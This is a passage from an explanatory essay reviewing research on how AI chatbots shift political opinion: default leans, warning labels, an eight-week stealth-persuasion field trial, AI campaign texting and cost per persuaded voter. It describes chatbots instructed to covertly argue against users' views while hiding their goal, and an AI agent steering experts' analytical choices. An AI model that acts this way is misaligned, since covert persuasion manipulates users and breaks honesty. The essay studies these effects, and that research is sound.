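When a chatbot leans to one side without being told to, the facts it gives don't all support that side. Suppose a model makes 12 claims about an issue, seven for one side and five for the other. If opposing claims cancel out and each is worth 0.3 points, the user would shift by 0.6 points, compared with 3.6 if all 12 claims were on one side. This is a rough illustration, since the 0.3 comes from a correlation between prompts and persuasion. But it shows why a chatbot can be very persuasive when instructed to argue for a side and have no detectable effect without that instruction. The debating results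 show how persuasive a chatbot could be if somebody chose to use it that way, but they are weak evidence of what a mild lean does by default.

### Defences in conversation

Warnings did not reduce a slanted writing assistant's influence on users' attitudes. They work better in conversations with a chatbot, but how well depends on what people learn from them.

The weakest measure is making sure users know they are dealing with an AI, which the EU's AI Act has required of chatbot providers since August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label for this purpose on 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy with a chatbot that presented itself as part of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label gave people no new information,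 since at least 98% of participants in every group realised that they were talking to an AI.

A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. They shifted by 6.3 points, half as much. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early.

People may not need to know a chatbot's specific instructions to be less swayed by it. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a paragraph explaining that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. This reduced the change in attitudes by 48%. Adding which side the chatbot would take made no significant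 difference. The paragraph also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

Both studies measured attitudes immediately after the conversation. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to manipulate them may be reluctant to admit that it changed their views, so demand effects could explain part of the apparent protection.

A third approach is to attack the model as biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The strongest warning claimed that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell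 by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with this one, so the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%).

Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. This may be why warnings help in a chat but not with autocomplete, where users can't argue with the suggestions.

In this experiment, though, ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning made it less effective at correcting people's misconceptions. Accusations of bias can make users more resistant to a chatbot whether its claims are misleading or accurate.

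These defences also work better against deliberate persuasion than against an undisclosed lean. A campaign can publish the instructions it gave its chatbot, but a lean that comes from training has no such instructions to publish. A company could instead tell users which way its model tends to lean, but judging by DiGiuseppe and Robison's results, users with opposing views would then discount its accurate answers too.

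## From individual shifts to public opinion

A shift too small to notice in one person can still matter if it happens in millions of people. Most chatbot users rely on a handful of models, so one company's choice of training data or system prompt can affect a large part of the public. Newspapers and television channels have had audiences of that size too, but critics could see what those audiences saw, which is harder with chatbots because the conversations are private.

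Rival campaigns largely cancel each other out. If each party's advertising wins over one voter in a hundred, the result hardly changes. A lean that most popular models share has no rival influence to offset it, so even a weak one could add up. This effect depends on the models leaning the same way, however. The left lean that Schaul found varied widely in strength, and sycophancy limits any common direction.

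The influence may also reach people who never use a model. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistant changed people's writing more than their opinions, so anyone reading a thread of their replies would see more support for one side than the writers felt.

Finally, some elections are very close. Naaman's example is a shift among 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. Donald Trump won that state in 2016 by about 44,000 votes out of roughly six million. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the result would have been reversed if about 22,000 Trump voters, less than 0.4% of all voters, had switched to his opponent.

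### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Far fewer adults, 8% or roughly 21 million people, consult them about elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Pew surveyed 5,273 adults for that figure between 12 and 18 October, about three weeks before the midterms (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Most of the 8% wanted to know about candidates or issues, and many checked facts. Some voters also asked a chatbot whom to vote for (NPR, 2026, *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*).

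The share of people who encounter a model's political lean is probably between 8% and 50%. Someone who asks why rents are rising may get a slanted answer without thinking of it as election information, but many people only ask for recipes or help with code.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion forces exposure. Participants write about standardised tests or discuss gun control because the task requires it. In ordinary use, people don't have to raise these subjects.

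Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered field experiment without that requirement. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a custom-built chatbot that stealthily argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly about the policy

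Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to have an openly persuasive conversation.

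An effect of 0.034 is hard to tell from zero. If the three groups were equal in size and people's first and last answers correlated at 0.8, the margin of error would be about ±0.05. The true effect could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.085, which is still less than a quarter of the effect of one open conversation.

The average presumably includes people who never mentioned the policy, so the effect on those who did could be much larger. If only one participant in ten brought it up, the whole effect would have to come from that tenth, who would have moved by 0.34 standard deviations, about as far as people moved after an open argument. If everyone brought it up, the stealthy arguments had almost no effect. This difference matters a great deal for someone who talks politics with a chatbot every day, but less for public opinion, because many users outside experiments will also never raise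 a given policy.

The comparison between stealth and open argument is also a little uneven. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its arguments were probably still fresh when participants answered, while some of the stealthy ones were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 faded to roughly a third or two-fifths of its size within a month, as effects did in the British and American persuasion experiments, it would be between 0.12 and 0.15, about four times the stealth effect rather than ten. Demand effects may also have inflated the 0.36, since the purpose of the open conversation was obvious.

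The experiment lasted only eight weeks and targeted one policy per person. A lean that comes from training can affect answers on dozens of issues, and a person's choice of party may depend on all of them. However, Kalla's chatbot had instructions to oppose its user every time the policy came up, which made it more one-sided than most deployed models. The result is therefore good evidence that a slant on a single issue does little within two months, but weaker evidence about the effect of a mild lean on every issue over ten years.

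### Multiplying exposure by persuasion

A simple formula connects the experiments to public opinion:

population shift = share of people exposed × average shift among them

Kalla's stealth result fits an everyday chatbot with a hidden slant. The open conversation is closer to what some campaigns tried in 2026, when they began texting voters with AI chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how these chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day using material the campaign has approved. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI".

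Few voters reply to such texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that heard back from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. The group behind AI texts supporting Chris Taylor in a Wisconsin court race told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received them and just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a texting firm gave a rate of 5% to 10%, but the firm has an interest in the number being high.

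The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Illustration | Share exposed | Shift among them | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden slant in everyday chatbots | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| AI texts, 1.7% reply | 1.7% | 21 points | 0.36 points |
| AI texts, Wisconsin reply rate | 0.9% | 21 points | 0.19 points |
| AI texts, the firm's reply rates | 5–10% | 21 points | 1.1–2.1 points |

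The 0.5-point estimate holds only if every popular chatbot has a slant as deliberate as the one in Kalla's experiment, all the slants run in the same direction, and the public responds as the participants did. Half of adults is the right share to use, rather than the 8% who look up election information, because Kalla's 1-point effect already averages in participants who didn't raise politics. Multiplying by 8% would adjust for such people twice.

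The figures for texts hold only if everyone who replies has a conversation as persuasive as Kalla's, and most people don't. Tadepalli reports that only 10% to 20% of the people who answered stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour is longer than necessary, since the British conversations averaged nine minutes, but the texting firm also found that only 10% to 20% of repliers exchanged ten or more messages. If a fifth of the people who reply have a real conversation and the rest don't move at all, the shift falls from 0.36 points to 0.07. These shifts also apply only to the voters a campaign targets, not to the whole electorate.

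Half a point is more than the 0.4% of voters who could have changed the result in Pennsylvania, but it is a shift in opinion on an economic policy, not in votes. The pro-Harris chatbot that Lin and colleagues tested raised her share of planned votes by only 2.1 percentage points. Replacing 21 with 2.1 reduces the 0.36 points to 0.036, or about 2,000 people in an electorate of six million. A rival campaign could offset part of that effect with its own texts.

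### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign can pay to reach more people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much this would cost, starting from the idea that a voter must receive a message before accepting it.

Two studies compared persuasiveness among people who had to take part. In the first, with 5,198 people, one group talked with a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second study, which used a newer model and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, also found no advantage for the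 chatbot.

Then they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If a conversation permanently persuades one person in twenty, as the tuition study roughly suggested, each persuaded voter costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Offering people a dollar to chat brought this down to $53, and recruiting through the paid-survey site Prolific brought it down to $48. The estimate for an ordinary YouTube video advertisement was $100.

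The chatbot looks cheaper than advertising mainly because Chen and colleagues reduced only the advertisements' effect to account for real-world conditions. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for advertisements and 100% for the chatbot. With the median answer instead, a persuaded voter would cost about $7 through YouTube, far less than through a chatbot. Some difference is reasonable, because people who choose to start a conversation are probably more attentive than people waiting for a video to begin. But a hundredfold difference is hard to defend, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real-world effect.

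The other obstacle was reaching enough people. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered payment, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. Recruiting through Prolific is the cheapest method, but the platform has only about 110,000 American users, and recruiting all of them would yield 5,500 votes.

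Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. More persuasive models lower the cost of each persuaded voter among people who agree to chat, but they don't increase the number who agree.

### The sceptics and the 2026 midterms

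Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view the person already holds is harder still. The claim about attention has broad support. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers worked on the large British experiments, says it is unclear how far people would choose to have long, fact-filled conversations like those in the experiments. The claim about existing views fits the evidence less well, because attentive participants did change their views, often by several points.

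Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

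The polling part of this argument is weak. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) confirms that the error was large. A political scientist quoted in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) named late developments and faulty polls as possible causes. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, mostly blames faulty polls. Polls in the last three weeks had Democrats ahead by about 9 points nationally, and they were on course to win by about 14. Morris found that pollsters had mostly reached a politically representative public but misjudged who would vote. If so, the error is weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind late. Someone could use the same five points to argue that left-leaning chatbots had helped the Democrats, but that claim would be just as poorly supported. In any case, a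 shift of 0.36 points would be too small to detect next to an error of that size.

Viewers also can't question an AI-generated advertisement, even though a model may have produced its pictures or script, so the failure of these advertisements is weak evidence about conversations with a model. Tadepalli's other main example has a similar limit. In OpenAI's first report on covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else replied.

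These campaigns failed to get people's attention, which a popular chatbot already has. Its users ask their own questions and want to read the answers, so the campaigns' failure is poor evidence about the effects of a political slant in a chatbot people chose to use. Kalla's experiment is much better evidence, and it supports the sceptics' conclusion for a different reason. People who pay attention to a chatbot aren't necessarily paying attention to politics, and a hidden slant can only influence them when the conversation reaches the subject it concerns.

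Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that today's models out-persuade professionals in the real world, but warns that the models' persuasive abilities are surprisingly hard to measure.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion has political consequences mainly when people act on it. Two preregistered experiments from April 2026, with 14,779 participants, measured actions directly. Conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. Giving people information changed their attitudes, as in earlier studies, but there was no sign that it drove their actions.

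AI can also persuade people to give money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People can sign or donate on the spot when asked, but voting usually happens days or weeks after a conversation, and an everyday chatbot with a political lean rarely asks its users to do anything. Still, these results make attitude shifts a poor guide to behaviour, because a chatbot might change many opinions without changing any votes, or get people to act without changing what they think.

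Some of the opinion change may also be welcome. People often revise their views after studying a policy and discussing it with others, and few would call that manipulation. DeliberationBench tests whether the shifts that models cause resemble those that informed deliberation produces. A close resemblance would suggest that users are learning something, but a few companies would still influence which facts they learn.

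Attitude surveys can miss AI's influence on people's work. In an October 2026 trial, experts followed an AI agent's assigned lean in 86% of analytical decisions. That figure probably overstates the agent's effect, since the experts would probably have made some of those decisions anyway. But an analyst who accepts a slanted choice of data or method can pass the slant on to everyone who reads the analysis, even if the analyst's own answers to a political survey stay the same.
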